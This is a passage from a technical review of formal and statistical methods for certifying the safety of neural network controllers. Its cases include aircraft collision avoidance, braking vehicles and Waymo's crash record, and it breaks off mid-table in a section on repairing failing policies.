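*Automated and Formal Synthesis of Neural Barrier Certificates for Dynamical Models* (2020) describes a loop of two programs for this. A learner trains the network to meet the barrier conditions at a random sample of states. A verifier then searches the whole region for a state that breaks them. If it finds one, the learner adds that state to the sample and trains again. The learner can make any number of mistakes, because the certificate counts only once the verifier has proved it. *Neural Proofs for Sound Verification and Control of Complex Systems* (2025) reports that this pairing of an imprecise learner and an exact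 verifier works surprisingly well on many kinds of certificate. (A later section discusses training the policy and its certificate together.)

The verification problem closely resembles the open-loop problems described earlier. Li and colleagues chain the policy, the equations of motion and the certificate into a single function, then use α,β-CROWN to bound it over a box of states, splitting the box where necessary. The tool can process tens of thousands of pieces at once on a graphics processor. Each check involves one decision by the policy, whereas the pole-balancing proof in the last section had to cover 500 consecutive decisions.

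One difficulty is that α,β-CROWN works on boxes, while an invariant is rarely a box. Requiring V to fall throughout a box B usually fails even when a valid certificate exists, because the corners of the box contain states that no certificate could cover. Li and colleagues therefore check that every x in B satisfies

(V(x′) ≤ (1 − κ) V(x) and x′ is in B) or V(x) ≥ ρ.

The last part exempts states outside the region to be certified. Requiring x′ to be in B prevents the system from leaving the box and reaching a state where V has not been checked.

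The proof can also fail at the target, where V and its permitted change are both 0, because any looseness in the bounds breaks it. For continuous motion, Li and colleagues exclude a small region around the target and prove that every run from the larger region enters the small one and stays there. This shows that a drone ends up hovering close to the target, but not that it settles exactly on it.

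Yang, Hu and colleagues (2024), in *Scalable Synthesis of Formally Verified Neural Value Function for Hamilton-Jacobi Reachability Analysis*, use another kind of certificate. Let c(x) be positive when state x breaks a safety limit. They define the value V(x) as the highest c on the entire run that starts at x, which means that

V(x) = max{c(x), V(x′)}.

For an exact solution, the states with V(x) ≤ 0 are exactly those from which the policy stays safe forever, so they form the largest region that can be certified. A trained network only approximates the solution, so its region may include states that lead to failure. Yang and colleagues therefore verify that every state with V(x) ≤ 0 also satisfies c(x) ≤ 0 and V(x′) ≤ 0, the second and third conditions for an inductive invariant.

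They obtained verified networks for nine control tasks with two to six state variables. The tasks became cersyve, a benchmark in the VNN-COMP competition. The benchmark has two networks per task, one from before training on counterexamples and one from after. Ladner and colleagues point out that cersyve covers its entire state space, whereas the ACAS Xu properties cover only part of theirs and image benchmarks cover tiny changes to particular images.

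The networks are small, with between 1,000 and 4,000 parameters according to Kaulen and colleagues, compared with 13,000 for one ACAS Xu network. Even so, Yang and colleagues found that verifying a fairly small certificate for a system with four state variables could take more than two hours. Most earlier methods handled fewer than four variables. One exception handled a six-variable quadrotor, but training took hours and the certified region was small.

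Researchers disagree about the best tool for problems of this size. Yang and colleagues chose mixed-integer linear programming, a standard optimisation method that represents each unit's on/off state by a variable equal to 0 or 1. They argued that advanced verifiers, designed for image classifiers, do worse on small networks with few inputs. Li and colleagues hold that such exact methods scale poorly because they make little use of graphics processors. The advanced verifiers have also improved since 2024. The α,β-CROWN team reported to the 2025 competition that a new technique could more than halve the time needed to verify neural Lyapunov functions.

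### Proving a rule, then proving that the network obeys it

Engineers often know which actions are safe even if they don't know which are best. In *Provably Safe Neural Network Controllers via Differential Dynamic Logic*, Teuber, Mitsch and Platzer use this knowledge instead of training a certificate. Their method, VerSAILLE, has three steps.

1. Engineers write a general rule, called a control envelope, that lists the permitted actions in each state. They prove in differential dynamic logic that any controller that obeys the rule is safe, however many times it acts. This is the logic that Jeannin and colleagues used for ACAS X, and the proof supplies an inductive invariant.
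2. A program turns the rule into a formula that determines whether a given action is permitted in a given state.
3. A network verifier searches the invariant for a state in which the network's action breaks the formula. If there is none, the network is one of the controllers covered by the first proof, so it is safe for unlimited time.

For the braking vehicle, the rule could be "choose any action that leads to one of the 14 safe states". The k = 3 policy follows this rule in all 14. The k = 2 policy breaks it at (3, 1) and (3, 2). The k = 2 policy also crashes from three other safe states, (4, 0), (5, 1) and (5, 2), because they lead to these two. The rule permits its choices in those three states, so the check flags only the two states where the policy chooses wrongly.

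The proof about the rule doesn't depend on the network, so engineers can reuse it whenever they retrain.

In the cruise-control case study, the car in front drives at a constant speed. Let p be the gap, v the relative velocity (negative when the gap is closing) and B the strongest braking. The invariant is

p > 0 and 2Bp ≥ v²,

which means that the gap is at least the distance the car needs to match the other's speed. The rule always permits full braking. It permits another acceleration a only if full braking would still be enough at the next decision, at most T seconds later:

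2B(p + vT + aT²/2) > (v + aT)².

A further condition rules out a collision between decisions.

These formulas contain squares, but standard network verifiers accept only linear conditions. Teuber and colleagues' second method, Mosaic, therefore encloses each curve between straight segments, divides the inputs into regions with straight edges, and passes each region to an ordinary verifier. Some of the counterexamples the verifier returns are false alarms caused by this approximation. To identify them, Mosaic uses an exact solver to test the original nonlinear condition. This test has only the network's few inputs as unknowns, because a ReLU network is linear wherever its units keep their on/off states.

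The division into regions matters because the conditions can combine in many ways. One aircraft network had up to 39 trillion combinations, which Mosaic reduced to about 19,000 queries. Without this preparation, six general-purpose solvers failed on two of the cruise-control problems. They ran out of memory, exceeded 12 hours or returned "unknown". Teuber and colleagues' tool, N3V, solved the two problems in 87 and 124 seconds.

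The first of those problems involved a network with four layers of 64 units, which N3V found unsafe. About 3 per cent of its inputs led to unsafe actions, and some of these caused crashes in simulation. Teuber and colleagues retrained the network twice, starting about 13 per cent of the training runs inside the counterexample regions. N3V then proved the new network safe except at very small gaps, where an emergency brake could take over.

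Teuber and colleagues also tried closed-loop tools on this problem. On 0.009 per cent of the states, one tool took 711 seconds to prove safety for a tenth of a second, and three others proved nothing. The comparison favours N3V, because people had already supplied the invariant and the proof about the cars' motion. But giving the invariant to a closed-loop tool didn't solve the problem. The tool couldn't represent the curved edge, so the researchers had to leave out states close to it. With some settings, the tool then approved the original, unsafe network, because the dangerous decisions were in the omitted states.

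### Counterexamples in collision avoidance

For aircraft, Teuber and colleagues took the rule from Jeannin and colleagues' safe regions and checked eight VerticalCAS networks, one for each previous advisory other than "clear of conflict". Each network has six layers of 45 units. The check covered cases where the intruder flies level and the aircraft are between 6 and 40 seconds from losing horizontal separation.

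| Previous advisory | Result | Hours | Counterexample regions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Do not climb | safe | 0.35 | none |
| Do not descend | safe | 0.28 | none |
| Descend at 1,500 ft/min | unsafe | 5.45 | 49,428 |
| Climb at 1,500 ft/min | unsafe | 5.18 | 34,658 |
| Strengthen descent to 1,500 ft/min | unsafe | 4.05 | 5,360 |
| Strengthen climb to 1,500 ft/min | unsafe | 4.89 | 11,323 |
| Strengthen descent to 2,500 ft/min | unsafe | 3.66 | 5,259 |
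| Strengthen climb to 2,500 ft/min | unsafe | 4.45 | 7,846 |

In one counterexample, the network reverses an earlier advisory to climb and tells the pilot to descend, which leads to an NMAC six seconds later. The proof for "do not climb" succeeded only because the exact solver ruled out false alarms that straight-line approximation alone had produced. The two networks that passed are safe only in a narrow sense. The check ignores any "clear of conflict" advice, and Teuber and colleagues found counterexamples for both networks when the intruder was climbing or descending.

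These failures seem to conflict with Julian and Kochenderfer's proof that VerticalCAS avoids NMACs with level intruders, probably because the two checks cover different states. Julian and Kochenderfer followed encounters from the beginning, so they considered a previous advisory to climb only where the networks could have issued one. N3V checks every previous advisory in every state of the invariant, including combinations that may never arise in an encounter. A counterexample to an invariant therefore warrants investigation but doesn't by itself show that the policy fails in service.

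In a third case study, Teuber and colleagues trained a network to steer a Zeppelin around obstacles in gusty wind. It flew 30,000 time steps without a crash, but N3V then found potentially unsafe actions in large parts of the input space. Testing missed these actions because they lead to a crash only after particular sequences of gusts, which almost never occur when the simulator draws gusts at random.

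### When no certificate turns up

Every safe policy has an inductive invariant, because the set of all states the loop visits meets the three conditions. But that set may have a complicated shape, and the chosen type of function may be unable to describe any suitable set.

Suppose an engineer allows only straight-line barriers, h = p − mv − b, for the car that brakes at 5 metres per second squared. At 20 metres per second it needs 40 metres to stop, so it is safe from 60 metres away. While it brakes, h changes at the rate −v + 5m, which must not be negative, so m must be at least 4 at 20 metres per second. b must be at least 0 to exclude positions beyond the wall when the car is stationary. The barrier therefore requires a gap of at least 80 metres, and no straight line can certify the start at 60. The curved barrier p − v²/10 can. Neural networks can represent far more shapes, but more flexible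 functions are usually harder to verify.

A search can also find a region that is too small to be useful. The state (1, 0) alone is an inductive invariant for the braking vehicle, but it only shows that a vehicle parked next to the wall stays parked. An empty region satisfies both properties that Yang and colleagues verify, because it contains no state that could violate them. They found that training on counterexamples tends to shrink the region, sometimes until it is empty. To counter this, they look for safe states just outside the region that lead into it in one step, and train the network to include them. Readers of such a certificate need to know whether the region contains the states in which the policy will start.

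The certified region may also end at the limits of the training data. Teuber and colleagues' cruise-control proof assumes that the gap to the car in front never exceeds 100. If the gap grows beyond that, the guarantee no longer applies, even though the danger of a collision has decreased.

### Small errors over a long time

Unlimited time makes a proof more sensitive to errors in the plant equations. Suppose the car behind the lorry brakes slightly less than it should, so that its excess speed after each second is w/2 + 0.01 instead of w/2. Then g − w is no longer constant but falls by 2 centimetres per second. That is only 10 centimetres over five seconds, but a car that began with g − w = 15 hits the lorry after about twelve and a half minutes. The policy never corrects the drift because it reacts only to speed, not to the gap.

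A certificate can allow for such errors if someone can bound them. Li and colleagues give a condition for disturbances that raise V by at most ν in each step:

V(x′) ≤ (1 − κ) V(x) + ν.

If ν is at most κρ, a system that starts with V no higher than ρ keeps V at or below ρ, because the shrinkage at level ρ is at least as large as the disturbance. For the car's excess speed, κ is ½ and ν is 0.01, so the speed certificate still holds for any ρ of at least 0.02 metres per second. The gap certificate no longer holds, because nothing shrinks the error in the gap.

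The same issue arises when researchers simplify the plant to make verification easier. Yang and colleagues' method requires the policy and the plant to be piecewise linear. Kaulen and colleagues describe another benchmark in which a small ReLU network, trained to imitate a quadrotor's motion, replaces the equations for that motion. A proof about the network holds for the quadrotor only if someone bounds the difference between their motions and includes it in the conditions.

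*Validation of Neural Network Controllers for Uncertain Systems Through Keep-Close Approach* (Zenati and Aouf, 2026) compares an uncertain system under neural network control with a reference model already known to be robust, and models the deviation between them as a new dynamical system. Lyapunov theory then gives worst-case bounds on the deviation, both accumulated over time and at its peak. Integral quadratic constraints represent the uncertain parts, such as time delays and motion missing from the model, by limiting what an unknown component can output for a given input. For example, if the reference stays at least 10 metres from an obstacle and the deviation never exceeds 3 metres, the real system stays at least 7 metres away.

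Zenati and Aouf demonstrate the method on a one-joint robot arm and a model of the Apollo lander. The method doesn't require exact plant equations, but engineers must supply a safe reference and limits on the uncertainty that hold for the real machine.

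## Does the model match the world?

Even a correct proof or calculation may not apply to the machine engineers have built, because every certificate depends on a model. Proofs and failure rates rely on different parts of that model. A proof needs limits on how the plant can move, such as the weakest climb a pilot might fly after an advisory. It holds no matter how often pilots come close to a limit, as long as they never cross it. A failure rate needs a distribution of situations that matches the ones the policy will meet. Both also depend on assumptions about what the sensors report and which outcomes count as unsafe.

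People who prefer statistical methods accuse provers of choosing limits that let the proof succeed. The best proof for HorizontalCAS, for example, required an intruder that never turns, and a slight error in the ownship's turn rate was enough to break it. Provers reply that their limits are at least explicit, so anyone can compare them with real behaviour. If a policy never fails while the assumptions hold, then

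probability of failure ≤ probability that some assumption is broken.

If pilots exceed the limits in one encounter in a thousand, the proof still shows that at most one encounter in a thousand ends in an NMAC. But someone has to estimate that frequency from data, so the proof alone can't establish how safe the aircraft is.

Provers object that the distribution behind a failure rate is a guess about the future. Statisticians reply that it comes from recorded traffic and that a certificate can allow for moderate errors in it. If no situation is more than c times as common in reality as in the model, the real failure probability is at most c times the certified one, because each failing situation counts at most c times as much. When the k = 2 braking vehicle moved to its second site, starts at (3, 2) became 500 times as common, so c is 500, and the failure probability rose from 0.001 to 0.5.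 This bound doesn't cover real situations that the model never generates, since no finite c applies to them.

### One assumption, two verdicts

The 2026 round of ARCH-COMP includes a test in which only the pilot's behaviour changes. In the encounter Sasaki and colleagues describe, the ownship is descending towards an intruder 129 to 133 feet below it. A VerticalCAS network gives advice every second for ten seconds. When it tells the pilot to climb or stop descending, the pilot may accelerate upwards at 8.0, 9.4 or 10.7 feet per second squared.

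Some tools can't follow every combination of the pilot's choices, so the organisers let them use one of two fixed rules, in which the pilot always picks either the middle acceleration or the one that brings the aircraft closer together. Two tools, CORA and CROWN-Reach, tried both rules and reached the same verdicts.

| Initial climb rate (feet per second) | Middle acceleration | Worst acceleration |
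|---|---|---|
| −19.5 | verified | verified |
| −22.5 | verified | violated |
| −25.5 | violated | violated |
| −28.5 | violated | violated |

For −22.5, the two verdicts depend on a difference of about 5 feet. This assumes that the network immediately tells the pilot to stop descending, which fits all eight results. A pilot who starts 129 feet above the intruder and accelerates at 9.4 gets no closer than about 103 feet at any of the one-second checks. At 8.0, the pilot gets within about 98 feet, which is below the 100-foot limit.

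Even the "worst" column doesn't cover every possible pilot. Its rule picks the action that looks most dangerous in the current second, but a different action might lead the network to give worse advice later. The benchmark's specification requires safety under all possible choices, which neither rule establishes.

The verdicts also depend on what counts as unsafe. The benchmark runs from 25 to 15 seconds before the aircraft lose horizontal separation. It treats any height difference below 100 feet as a violation, even though the aircraft are still far apart horizontally. None of the violations in the table is an NMAC by the usual definition, which also requires the aircraft to be close horizontally.

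A second benchmark shows that the controller's timing also matters. A network has to bring a tilted pendulum within a permitted range of angles in half a second and keep it there for another half second. CORA, CROWN-Reach and JuliaReach modelled a network that sets the torque every 0.05 seconds and holds it constant in between, and all three proved that the network succeeds. immrax modelled a network that updates the torque continuously, and found a starting state from which the pendulum reaches the permitted range too late.

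Holding each torque between updates probably works better than continuous control because the network applies less torque as the pendulum approaches its target, so a torque held from an earlier moment is slightly too strong and gets the pendulum there sooner. If so, the controller's success depends on a delay, and running it on a faster computer could invalidate the proof.

### Intruders that accelerate

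Jeannin and colleagues' proofs assume that the intruder flies straight, so the intruder can't obey an advisory. The proofs therefore don't cover encounters in which both aircraft carry ACAS X and receive coordinated advice, or encounters in which either aircraft turns.

Kouskoulas and colleagues removed these restrictions with a three-step method that treats horizontal and vertical motion separately, since an NMAC requires the aircraft to be too close both horizontally and vertically at the same moment.

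1. Find every time interval in which the aircraft might be within 500 feet horizontally. Turning aircraft can meet more than once. In one example with circular paths, the intervals run from 11.2 to 20.7 seconds and from 43.5 to 53.0 seconds.
2. Calculate the highest and lowest altitude each aircraft could reach at every moment, given limits on its vertical speed and acceleration. The intruder can start from a range of altitudes, to allow for sensor error.
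3. Check that, throughout each interval, the lowest possible altitude of one aircraft is more than 100 feet above the highest possible altitude of the other.

A proof in Coq, a program that checks mathematical proofs, shows that the vertical part of this test is correct. The theorem holds however the pilots vary their acceleration within the limits, so it covers infinitely many flight paths.

Allowing the intruder to accelerate can greatly reduce the number of encounters in which an advisory is provably safe. In the earlier example, two aircraft 10,000 feet apart closed at 500 feet per second, and "Climb at 1,500 feet per minute" was safe against any level intruder that started less than 336 feet above the ownship. If the intruder may accelerate upwards at 3 feet per second squared, it could climb about 660 feet by the time the aircraft have passed each other, 21 seconds after the advisory.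 The advisory is then provably safe only if the intruder starts at least 276 feet below the ownship.

The new test let Kouskoulas and colleagues examine coordinated advisories for the first time, which is how they found the 3,301 states in which slowly closing aircraft end up in an NMAC. At a closing speed of 100 feet per second, two aircraft can take ten seconds to pass through the zone in which they are too close horizontally. In one such encounter, the aircraft fly nearly parallel paths while the intruder descends at 8,500 feet per minute and the ownship at 2,500. ACAS X tells one pilot not to descend and the other to maintain vertical speed. Twelve seconds into the encounter there is an NMAC, and the aircraft come within 16 feet of each other in altitude. A different pair of advisories would have guaranteed safety. Jeannin and colleagues' test left out intruders that manoeuvre, so it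 could not have exposed this problem however many states they checked.

The published run still used a simple model in other respects. It covered a prototype and a subset of states, and it assumed straight horizontal paths although the theorem allows turns. Kouskoulas and colleagues acknowledge that simulators can describe motion more precisely than their proofs do, but only for a finite number of flight paths.

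### When the input is an image

The verified collision avoidance networks take a few physical quantities as input, such as distance and speed, so an engineer can describe "an intruder less than 2,000 feet away" with one inequality. A car that steers by camera might take an image of 640 by 480 pixels with three colour values per pixel, which is 921,600 numbers. Nearly all combinations of those numbers look like random noise, and nobody knows a formula that describes all images of a closed road and no others.

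A verifier could start from one real photograph and allow every pixel to change slightly. The resulting set of images is easy to describe, but it leaves out most of what changes on a road. If the sun goes down or the car moves a metre to the left, most pixels change by more than the permitted amount.

Another option is to leave the image out of the proof and assume a limit on the error of the perception system, the software that turns images into estimates of distance and speed. Suppose the braking vehicle misjudges its distance from the wall by at most one cell. The k = 3 policy is no longer safe, because at (3, 2) it may read the distance as 4, speed up and enter (1, 2), from which it can't stop. The k = 4 policy is still safe from every start except (1, 2), because it reads a true distance of 3 as at most 4 and so brakes in time. With an error of two cells, the k = 4 policy fails too.

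A limit on measurement error gives the engineer a precise requirement for the camera, but the engineer still has to show by testing that the camera meets it. The result therefore combines a proof about the controller with a statistical claim about perception. The limit also doesn't cover cases where the system fails to notice an obstacle at all.

In the thesis proposal *Practical Techniques for Reachability-Based Safety Verification of Real-World Neural Feedback Loops*, Rober (2025) points out that existing verification techniques typically assume a network that receives the full state and controls the plant directly. Real systems usually have separate modules for estimating the state, planning a path and carrying out the plan, any of which may contain a neural network. Methods exist for verifying a learned estimator combined with a learned controller, but Rober writes that they can't handle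 a planner that solves an optimisation problem at every step, and that there is no established way to include standard components such as map-based localisation in verification.

Some work Rober cites uses generative models, which produce artificial images. An engineer can train one to turn a state and a few extra numbers into the image a camera might see, then feed that image to the controller. The verifier has a handful of inputs instead of a million, but its proof covers only images the generator can produce. If the generator can't produce images of traffic cones, the proof doesn't apply to a road with cones.

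Statistical testing needs only a supply of images, not a description of the whole set. A simulator can render millions, but the network may respond differently to simulated rain or glare than to real rain or glare. Recorded video avoids this problem for situations a camera has filmed, but it can't show what the camera would have seen if the car had steered differently, so it doesn't test the closed loop.

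### Testing the simulator itself

A tester can measure the difference between a simulator and a machine by running both from the same starts. Any failure of the real machine either also occurs in the simulation or is one that the simulator missed, so

real failure probability ≤ simulated failure probability + probability of a missed failure.

Suppose the simulator gives a failure probability of one in a billion, and the tester runs 300 pairs without finding a missed failure. The upper bound on the probability of a missed failure is then about 0.01 at 95 per cent confidence, and so is the bound on the probability of a real failure. But 300 real runs without a failure would have given the same bound without a simulator. The billions of simulated runs don't tighten it, because almost all of it comes from the 300 comparisons with reality.

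Engineers usually want to draw a stronger conclusion from how closely the simulated and real runs agree. If the simulated drone always stays at least 5 metres from every obstacle, and the real drone never strays more than 0.3 metres from its simulated path, a collision would require a deviation about 17 times as large as any yet seen. This is good evidence when small causes have small effects. It is weaker for a policy that switches between actions, such as the one driving the car that stops safely from 52 metres but crashes from 52.1. A simulator accurate to within 10 centimetres could predict a safe stop for a car that crashes.

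### Waymo's average and the closed road

Driverless taxis provide the largest body of field evidence on automated driving. Waymo, whose software relies on machine learning, had driven 271.3 million miles without a human driver by the end of June 2026. Its cars were involved in 0.67 crashes with a reported injury per million miles, 82 per cent lower than the estimated 3.77 for human drivers in the same areas. The rate of crashes with serious or fatal injuries was 95 per cent lower.

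On 5 November 2026, three Waymo cars entered an active construction closure on a freeway near Burlingame, California. The next day, another Waymo car tried to get past highway patrol cars that were holding back traffic. Associated Press' *California bans Waymo autonomous vehicles from state freeways* (2026) reports that the state's Department of Motor Vehicles barred the company's driverless cars from all California freeways, calling them an "imminent hazard". Waymo said the construction zone incidents involved no injuries or collisions.

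Waymo had already suspended freeway rides in May after similar incidents, then made corrections and gradually resumed service from late July, according to *Waymo says its robotaxis crash far less than humans* (Sataua, 2026). The department found that the cars kept entering construction zones despite the corrections.

The 82 per cent figure and the ban are compatible. The human benchmark excludes freeways, and Waymo has driven too few freeway miles for a separate comparison. The crash statistics also count only cases in which someone is hurt, so the figure wouldn't change however often a car entered a closure and hit nothing. The regulator's unsafe set includes driving among construction workers even when no one is hurt.

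Even on the streets it covers, a good average can hide very poor performance in rare situations. Suppose one mile in 10,000 involved a hazard that made Waymo's cars crash at 1,000 times the average human rate. This would add about 0.38 injury crashes per million miles. If the rate on all other miles were still 0.67, the total would be 1.05, which is 72 per cent below the human rate. Nothing in Waymo's data indicates a hazard this severe, but the overall percentage can't rule one out.

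In Waymo's data, the benefit varies by type of crash. Human drivers would have had an estimated 404 injury crashes with other vehicles at intersections, and Waymo had 15. For rear-end crashes, the numbers are 169 and 88. These counts include crashes that the other driver caused. The company says that it has too few miles to draw conclusions about deaths alone, and that its cities get little or no snow.

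The figures also combine many versions of the software. Bryan Reimer, who studies automated vehicles at MIT, told Sataua that this makes firm conclusions difficult, because today's cars may differ from those that drove many of the miles. Waymo replies that recent miles make up most of the total and that splitting the data by version would leave too few crashes to compare. Combining versions is still a problem for a statistical certificate, because its confidence limit applies to one fixed policy.

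An independent study by the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety, which American insurers fund, also found a large benefit. The institute's *Waymo's driverless cars crash less often than people* (2026) reports 68 per cent fewer crashes of the kind people would normally report to the police. The results for individual cities come from ABC7 San Francisco's *Study finds lower crash rate for Waymo vehicles in San Francisco* (2026) and, for Austin, from Benzinga's *Waymo Robotaxis Crashed 68% Less Than Human Drivers in Three Major Cities* (2026).

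| City | Change in injury crashes, to June 2026 (Waymo) | Change in police-reportable crashes, 2021 to 2024 (IIHS) |
|---|---|---|
| Phoenix | −71% | −76% |
| Los Angeles | −65% | −71% |
| San Francisco | −90% | −35% |
| Austin | −84% | higher than for human drivers |

San Francisco has the largest crash reduction of the four cities in Waymo's analysis, but in the institute's analysis its reduction is much smaller than that of Phoenix or Los Angeles. Different definitions of a crash may explain the disagreement, as could the different years and human benchmarks the studies use. Both studies support the conclusion that the cars crash less often overall, but estimates of how much safer they are in a particular city depend heavily on these choices.

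### What would narrow the dispute

Provers could include larger and better-founded errors in their models. In one ARCH-COMP benchmark, a simple car must reach a target despite an unknown error in its acceleration. The error is at most 0.0001, so it changes the speed by no more than 0.001 over the ten-second run. The target region allows any speed from −0.3 to 0.3. Sasaki and colleagues report that JuliaReach treats the error as constant throughout each run, so its proof doesn't cover an error that varies. An error limit based on measurements of a real car would make the proof harder but more informative.

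Those measurements can't establish an absolute limit on the error. If 300 independent test runs all stay within the assumed error, the tester can say with 95 per cent confidence that at most about 1 per cent of runs exceed it. By the inequality for broken assumptions, at most about 1 per cent of runs then fail, with the same confidence. The proof is most useful when the assumption is easier to test than the accident rate itself, as when every second of driving provides a measurement of braking strength.

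Engineers can also monitor the assumptions while the system is in service. A monitor could compare an intruder's acceleration with the limit in the proof, or check that the brakes have slowed the car as much as the model predicts. It has to detect the problem early enough for a safe response. If the k = 3 vehicle's brakes slip at (3, 2), a monitor can detect the slip only once the vehicle has reached (1, 2), when a crash is already certain. The monitor must also have its own source of information. If a car's perception system fails to detect a closed lane, a monitor that uses the same system will miss it too.

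Recorded data can test both kinds of assumption. Radar tracks show how often real intruder aircraft accelerate beyond the limit assumed in a proof, and how common each type of encounter is. Such data are harder to obtain for road vehicles. Axios' *Waymo robotaxis show lower crash rates* (2026) reports that Waymo is the only major robotaxi operator that voluntarily publishes its driverless mileage. Researchers can't calculate a crash rate without that figure. Even for Waymo, researchers had to discard about a quarter of the reported crashes because they were duplicates, happened off public roads or weren't actually crashes.

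Total mileage is also too coarse a measure for a hazard like the one near Burlingame. Three cars entered the closure, but calculating a failure rate also requires knowing how many closures Waymo's cars handled correctly. Three failures in 100 encounters would point to a basic defect, whereas three in 100,000 might be fewer than human drivers would have.

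## Certify a finished policy, or train one that can be certified?

Engineers can apply the methods described so far to an already trained policy, but when a proof fails, they often can't tell whether the policy is unsafe or merely hard to verify. Some researchers accept that risk, train for performance alone and rely on better verifiers. Others restrict the policy or its training so that a proof is likely to succeed. A third group leaves the policy unverified and puts a verified safeguard around it.

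One ARCH-COMP benchmark measures how much the training method affects verification. A simulated robot must steer around an obstacle and be in a goal region after six seconds. Two neural networks can control it, each with two hidden layers of 64 units. One was trained with ordinary reinforcement learning, and the other was trained on whole sets of states. Sasaki and colleagues report how long each verification tool took to produce a proof.

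| Tool | Conventional training | Training on sets |
|---|---|---|
| CORA | 412 s | 2.3 s |
| CROWN-Reach | 135 s | 22 s |
| JuliaReach | not proved | 7.6 s |
| immrax | no result | 33 s |

CORA gained the most, perhaps because it represents sets much as the training method does. But CROWN-Reach, which works differently, was also six times faster. The benchmark has only one controller of each kind, so it can't show how large the gain usually is.

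### Training on the verifier's bounds

Ordinary training improves a network's output at sampled points. The method in *Set-Based Training for Neural Network Verification* (2024) instead encloses the outputs for a whole set of inputs in a zonotope and calculates a separate correction for each point in the zonotope. Corrections towards the centre make the output set smaller, which helps a closed-loop verifier in every cycle. *Training Verifiably Robust Agents Using Set-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2024) extends this method to reinforcement learning, with one term in the training objective for accuracy and another for the size of the set. *Set-Based Training of Neural Barrier Certificates* (2026) uses the same approach for barrier functions.

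Li and colleagues describe a related method, certified training, which uses the bounds from α,β-CROWN. Suppose the property to be proved is g(x) > 0 throughout a region. The verifier divides the region into pieces and computes a lower bound L on g for each. Training then reduces the average of

max(0, −L)

over all the pieces. A piece stops contributing once its bound rises above zero, and the method splits any piece whose bound stays below. This works because the bounds come from ordinary matrix arithmetic, so the training program can calculate how each weight affects them. For a quadrotor that moves in two dimensions, certified training produced a model that was five times faster to verify than one trained on counterexamples.

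However, this objective penalises loose bounds as well as dangerous behaviour. The two-unit network from the section on output proofs never exceeds 1, but interval bounds prove only that it never exceeds 2. If the limit is 1.5, training on interval bounds will alter this network even though it already obeys the limit. Training could, for example, scale the output by 0.7, which lowers the bound to 1.4. The proof then succeeds, but the network has lost 30 per cent of its output range without becoming any safer. Linear bounds give exactly 1 for the same network, so training on them would not alter it. This kind of training therefore loses less performance when the verifier's bounds are tighter.

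### Policies made of lookup tables

Another approach is to choose a type of policy whose outputs don't need to be bounded. In *Differentiable Weightless Controllers*, Kresse and Lampert (2025) train controllers made of small lookup tables. Such a controller picks an action in three steps.

1. It compares each input with a list of thresholds and records the results as bits. With thresholds at 10, 20 and 30 metres, a distance of 24 metres becomes 1, 1, 0.
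2. Each table in the first layer reads six of these bits and outputs one bit. Six bits have 64 combinations, so the table has 64 entries. A second layer of tables reads the first layer's outputs in the same way.
3. For each action variable, such as the torque at one joint, the controller counts the ones in a group of final outputs and looks up the value for that count.

Gradient descent normally changes weights by small amounts, but a table entry can only be 0 or 1. The training method therefore estimates a gradient from how the output would differ if the table had read other entries. It also learns which six bits each table should read.

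The finished controller is a Boolean circuit. It takes the same action in all states between the same thresholds, so it divides the state space into box-shaped cells with one action each. Unlike the original ACAS X table, it doesn't interpolate, so no untested advice can appear between grid points. There are usually too many cells to list, since ten inputs with 63 thresholds each give 64¹⁰, or about 10¹⁸. But a reachability tool only has to evaluate the cells that its sets enter. It gets a single exact action in each, though it must split any set that crosses a cell boundary.

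Kresse and Lampert tested these controllers on five simulated robots. On four of them, the controllers scored about as well as standard networks. On HalfCheetah, a two-legged runner, their median score was 7,500, compared with 11,500 for the standard network. Networks with two- or three-bit weights reached 10,500 on the same task, so coarse weights alone don't explain the lower score.

### Searching with and without verification

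In *Proof-Carrying Evolution*, Jain, Sanchez-Hurtado and colleagues (2026) tested what happens when a search leaves verification until the end. Their task was the last metre or so of a spacecraft docking under a speed limit. Each candidate paired a linear controller with a quadratic Lyapunov function. Certifying a candidate required an exact proof that the function decreases at every step, that the spacecraft always stays within the speed limit, and that it docks from every planned start within N steps.

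In 20 runs, an evolutionary search randomly changed its best candidates and kept whichever did best in simulation. None of the 10,120 new designs it produced could be certified. The researchers then repeated the runs but reserved half the places among the survivors for certified candidates. This time, 515 of the 10,120 new designs were certified, and the search kept certified designs in every run.

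Because the search without verification did nothing to preserve good Lyapunov functions, Jain and colleagues checked whether its controllers could be certified with new ones. They tried the 9,399 controllers that had passed a quick numerical test and found certificates for only two. The same procedures did certify controllers from the initial population, so the search had moved towards controllers that are harder to certify.

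Jain and colleagues caution that failing to certify a controller doesn't show it is unsafe, since a different kind of certificate might exist for it. Their experiment covers only one task, one simple family of certificates and a search by random mutation, so it doesn't show that training for performance always has this effect. The conventionally trained navigation network, for example, turned out to be provable.

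The search also needs a suitable objective. When it kept certified candidates but ranked designs by simulated cost, the median guaranteed docking time was 344 steps; ranking them by the guaranteed time itself reduced the median to 152. Two OpenAI language models, GPT-6 Astra and GPT-5.6 Sol, proposed controllers and certificates together and reached medians of 38.5 and 38. A classical optimiser that also tuned the certificates reached 40, which suggests that much of the improvement came from choosing better certificates.

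### Repairing a policy that fails

Retraining a policy after a failed proof can change its behaviour everywhere and introduce new failures. Kresse and colleagues developed ReachECO to make smaller repairs, and named it after engineering change orders, which are small patches to finished circuits. It works on policies that take one action per cell, and they tested it on lookup-circuit controllers.

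1. It follows boxes of states forward from the starts. Each box lies in a single cell, so the policy takes one action throughout. ReachECO encloses all the states that can follow and splits the result at the cell boundaries.
2. If a box leads to an unsafe state, ReachECO tries other actions there.
3. If none of them works, it goes back to the box from the previous step and looks for an action that allows two safe steps. If necessary it goes back further and looks for three, four or more. Every box that might follow must also have a safe action available. ReachECO records regions where all the permitted actions lead to failure, so it doesn't search them again.
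4. Separate repairs may require different actions in the same cell. A constraint solver looks for one policy that satisfies them all and stays close to the original. If there is none, ReachECO goes back further for some of the repairs.
5. It resumes the forward calculation from the earliest step that the changes affect. If the sets stop growing, the policy is safe for unlimited time. Otherwise the proof covers a fixed number of steps.

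Under the k = 2 braking policy, with each state as its own cell, a vehicle at (3, 2) moves to (1, 2) and then hits the wall. No action at (1, 2) prevents the crash, so ReachECO goes back to (3, 2) and changes the action there to braking, which leads to a safe stop. It finds the same repair at (3, 1). Changing these two cells out of 15 prevents every avoidable crash, including those that start at a distance of four or five. Raising k to 3 would prevent the same crashes, but it would also change the action at (3, 0), where the old policy was already safe.

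On the chip, the patch is a small extra circuit that detects the repaired cells and adds a stored correction to the output. In all other cells the correction is zero, so the controller behaves exactly as before.

| Benchmark | Failures in sampled runs before repair | Extent of the change | Time for repair and proof |
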